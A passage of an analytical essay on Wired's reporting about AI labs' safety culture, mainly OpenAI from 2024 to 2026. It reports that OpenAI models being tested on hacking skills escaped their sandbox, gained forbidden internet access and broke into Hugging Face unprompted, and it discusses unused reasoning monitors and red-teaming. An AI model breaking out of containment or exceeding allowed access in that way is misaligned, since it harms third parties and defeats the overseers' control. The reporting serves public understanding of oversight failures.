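The organizers confirmed the exercise two months after Knight's story, in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the attackers from the 30 best performers in an earlier online contest, which 457 people had entered, and four developers submitted systems. The paper describes the setup but not the results. It names NIST as the organizers' partner in the online contest, but a year after the conference exercise, it still lists only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" for that event.

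The motive is much less certain. One participant suspected hostility to anything touching on diversity, and another theory was that officials now cared mainly about weapons of mass destruction. These explanations differ and come from unnamed people, so the evidence for any one of them is weak. It may also simply be awkward to publish a list of working attacks on four developers' products.

Still, some evidence supports the political explanation. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for this kind of testing, but it also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk guidance. The attackers had used that guidance and tested for disinformation, among other dangers. Publishing their report would have publicized categories that the White House wanted removed.

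NIST did publish some of the program's work. NIST (2025) is a report on the pilot that included the online contest, and NIST's publication list shows a planning manual for similar evaluations from September 2026. The contest had tamer goals, though. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong and a television guide reveal spoilers.

### Open models in 2026

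In March 2026 Wired reported, in a story on Knight's beat, that the chipmaker Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight AI models. A company that makes such a model releases its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anyone can download the model and study it. Wired drew on a financial filing and interviews with Nvidia executives who confirmed the plans, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*.

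AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the filing as a commitment to rent cloud computing over six fiscal years, both for research and for Nvidia's own cloud service. On that reading, the filing alone doesn't show that all the money will go to open models, and the link between the two depends on what Nvidia executives told Wired. Kari Briski, a vice president, said that building large models also tests Nvidia's data centers and helps it plan future hardware.

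Amazon's Ergo is open-weight too. It came first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported, though a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat it on at least one of them. On Amazon's private tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 percent, about 20 points below Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. Outside researchers can therefore study the internals of some very capable models, but they still need the companies to give them access to the strongest ones.

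## What has Wired reported about safety culture inside the labs?

A lab's safety culture is how far its habits and incentives let safety concerns change what it does. Model weights and published papers reveal little about this, so reporters learn about it mostly from people who work at the lab or have just quit. Between May 2024 and August 2026, Wired ran at least four such stories about OpenAI, two by Knight and one each by Robison and Zeff.

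### The end of the superalignment team

On May 17, 2024, Knight reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, ten months after announcing it. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, Wired also reported that other research groups would absorb the work and that OpenAI cofounder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

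OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved its long-term safety team, and Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* credits "Wired and other outlets" with the first confirmation. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with the rest of its research and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). By that account, the company was already breaking up the team before its leaders left.

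In his own explanation on X the same day, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. Brockman added, in a longer post that he and Altman both signed, that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

Four days after Knight's story, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got close to the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power. A half-dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions.

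The promise, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", was also vague. One source told Kahn the company never said whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest at the end. The last reading is very generous to OpenAI, and it fits the 1 to 2 percent that The New Yorker later reported. OpenAI closed the team within a year, so it never had to show which it meant.

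Nobody disputed that the team was short of chips, but Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after Altman's firing and return, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, Altman's return didn't create the shortage.

### The open letter of June 2024

*OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024), published less than three weeks after Knight's story on the team, covered an open letter from 13 current and former employees of frontier labs, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, said in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that several of the current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

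The signers asked companies to accept four principles. The first three appear in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, and the last in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024):

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against people who make it.
- They would set up a verifiable, anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organizations.
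- They would support a culture of open criticism.
- They would not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee would presumably decide when the other processes had failed. OpenAI prompted the first by making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox exposed the terms in May, Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never used it.

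OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. A company hotline is useful, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a route to a regulator.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the letter contained few specifics. In the Times, Kokotajlo's one concrete charge was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges were so thin. That is plausible, but the agreements would bind employees whether or not they had damning evidence, so this explanation gave readers little help in judging whether such evidence existed.

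In August, Kokotajlo made a claim that was easier to check, telling Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Platformer had remarked in June that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying, which was a fair description in 2024 but no longer was two years later.

### The paper on AGI

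In late June 2025, Robison reported that OpenAI had held back an internal research paper that defined AGI. *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (TBPN Digest, 2025) summarizes an interview she gave a few days later. According to the summary, her sources said that people inside OpenAI had cited the company's negotiations with Microsoft as the reason for holding the paper back. The summary garbles at least one name and includes only her sources' side, so it is more reliable for the gist of the story than for its wording.

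A definition of AGI mattered because a contract worth more than $13 billion let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI had achieved AGI. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the companies had once agreed to set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. OpenAI executives thought they were close to declaring AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called such declarations "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

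A paper by OpenAI's own researchers could have hurt either OpenAI or Microsoft. An easy definition of AGI would have helped OpenAI get out of its obligations sooner, while Microsoft could have cited a demanding one against OpenAI. Holding such a paper until the lawyers had finished looks worse at OpenAI than it would in most industries, where it would be ordinary caution. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, so the public also has an interest in how its researchers would recognize AGI.

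The Journal's reporting makes the motive Robison described more believable. It doesn't confirm that anyone suppressed the paper.

The companies later tried to settle the matter by agreeing that a panel of experts would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they hadn't said who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. In April 2026 they dropped the AGI clause, and Microsoft got a nonexclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Willison's evidence for the clause's removal was the companies' announcement, which made the terms "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

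OpenAI's leaders can now talk about AGI more freely than in 2025, when Microsoft's lawyers would have closely studied a remark about reaching it. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in 2026 by the technology business newsletter Stratechery, Brockman called the idea of AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI's newest model, the one before it or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it.

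### The 2026 incident and Zeff's report

OpenAI kept losing safety staff and reorganizing their teams. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission, and moved the seven employees elsewhere. Platformer broke the news in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Days later, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* relied on Wired's reporting about who would take over his teams.

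Also in July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Zeff's story, *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, followed in August. Unnamed current and former employees told him that pressure from competitors made it hard to put safety first. This claim is much harder to check than Knight's report of a closed team, because a company can confirm that a team is gone but can't easily prove or disprove how pressure affects hundreds of small decisions.

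OpenAI gave its fullest public reply to the incident on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company admitted that one of its teams had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' behavior. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't been running it on these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

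OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also said it had moved staff to safety and security work and put its largest planned training run on hold, at "significant cost". These steps are evidence that OpenAI sometimes puts safety first, although they came only after a break-in at another company.

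OpenAI blamed weak procedures, while Zeff's sources blamed competition. Both could be right, because people rushing to compete are less likely to follow up on an odd finding.

Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman harder, saying OpenAI didn't seem to have been particularly concerned about cybersecurity and asking why it hadn't tested its own defenses sooner. Brockman replied that the test did run in a sandbox, or isolated environment. He said OpenAI had now assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company, and that doing this a couple of months earlier, with weaker models to help, would have achieved much less. The interviewer granted that this was "kind of a valid point".

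This answer is only partial, because OpenAI didn't need a better model to tell the right people what a team had seen in May. Brockman also said that some of the company's best engineers had built an especially secure sandbox after seeing early in the year that such models were coming, but he didn't explain why the July tests could still reach the internet. He conceded that the response had required "a cultural change in a lot of ways", which is close to what the company's critics had been asking for.

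The strongest support for Zeff's sources came from a New York Times story on September 29. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening. Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus is a longtime critic of the industry and wants OpenAI's management replaced, but the evidence comes from the Times, which saw the messages. The employees had written them before anyone knew how the tests would end.

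Within days, David Robinson made a similar case under his own name. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay on October 3, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later, he repeated to NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

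Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The quotation comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His criticism carries extra weight because he had helped to run this process. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

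There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to split up its catastrophic-risk team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* observed that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Putting the specialists in biology and cybersecurity next to the engineers might fix that. The same article gives OpenAI credit for disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI deserves some credit, since it went public a day after connecting its models to the attack, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16, so OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent.

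### How much weight can unnamed sources bear?

OpenAI's employees have had good reasons to stay anonymous. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Those reasons grew stronger in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

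OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The three denied leaking to the press and published a four-page letter warning that abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside group auditing the incident. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. These details come from Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

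OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It hasn't published its specific reasons for the firings, so outsiders can't tell whether the denial is true. Either way, other employees now have to consider what they might lose by talking to a reporter, or even to an auditor. Some will stop talking, and those who continue may be the angriest or the ones who already plan to leave.

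That would make an existing problem worse, because people who think a company handles safety well already have little reason to contact Wired. There may be many of them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 unless Altman came back, though they also had a lot of money at stake.

Agreement between stories can mislead readers too. Zeff, the Times and Robinson all described a company in too much of a hurry, but a person who spoke to Zeff in August could have spoken to the Times in September, and readers can't tell how many separate witnesses there are. The emails help because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Robison seems to have applied a similar standard to another story in 2025. Other newspapers had printed that Meta was offering researchers $100 million each, but she told TBPN that she would want to see an offer letter before reporting the figure.

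### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

All four of these Wired stories are mainly about OpenAI. Wired's headline on the 2024 letter named only OpenAI, although a current and a former Google DeepMind employee had signed it. When OpenAI closed the superalignment team, Axios noted that Google and Meta had also scattered their safety teams, and that all three companies defended this by saying safety work belongs throughout a company. Critics answered that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions, an argument that applies to Google as much as to OpenAI.

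Four stories are too few to prove that Wired has gone easy on the other labs, and OpenAI has given reporters more to write about. Its board fired its chief executive, its safety leaders keep resigning in public, and its models broke into another company. A newsroom that treated every lab alike would still spend more time on OpenAI.

But leaks are a poor way to compare labs' safety cultures. A lab with few leaks may handle dissent well, or its employees may be more loyal, better paid or more frightened. Levy's work on Anthropic doesn't provide a better one, because he learned about its staff as the company's guest and later covered its dispute with the Pentagon, not its arguments over whether to delay a model. Other outlets have difficulties too. Platformer, which broke the story of OpenAI's mission alignment team, discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic.

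Asking all three labs the same questions would make the comparison fairer. These could include how much computing power their safety teams get, who can stop a training run and what happened the last time someone tried. At Google DeepMind, at least, one employee signed a public letter in 2024 while still working there.
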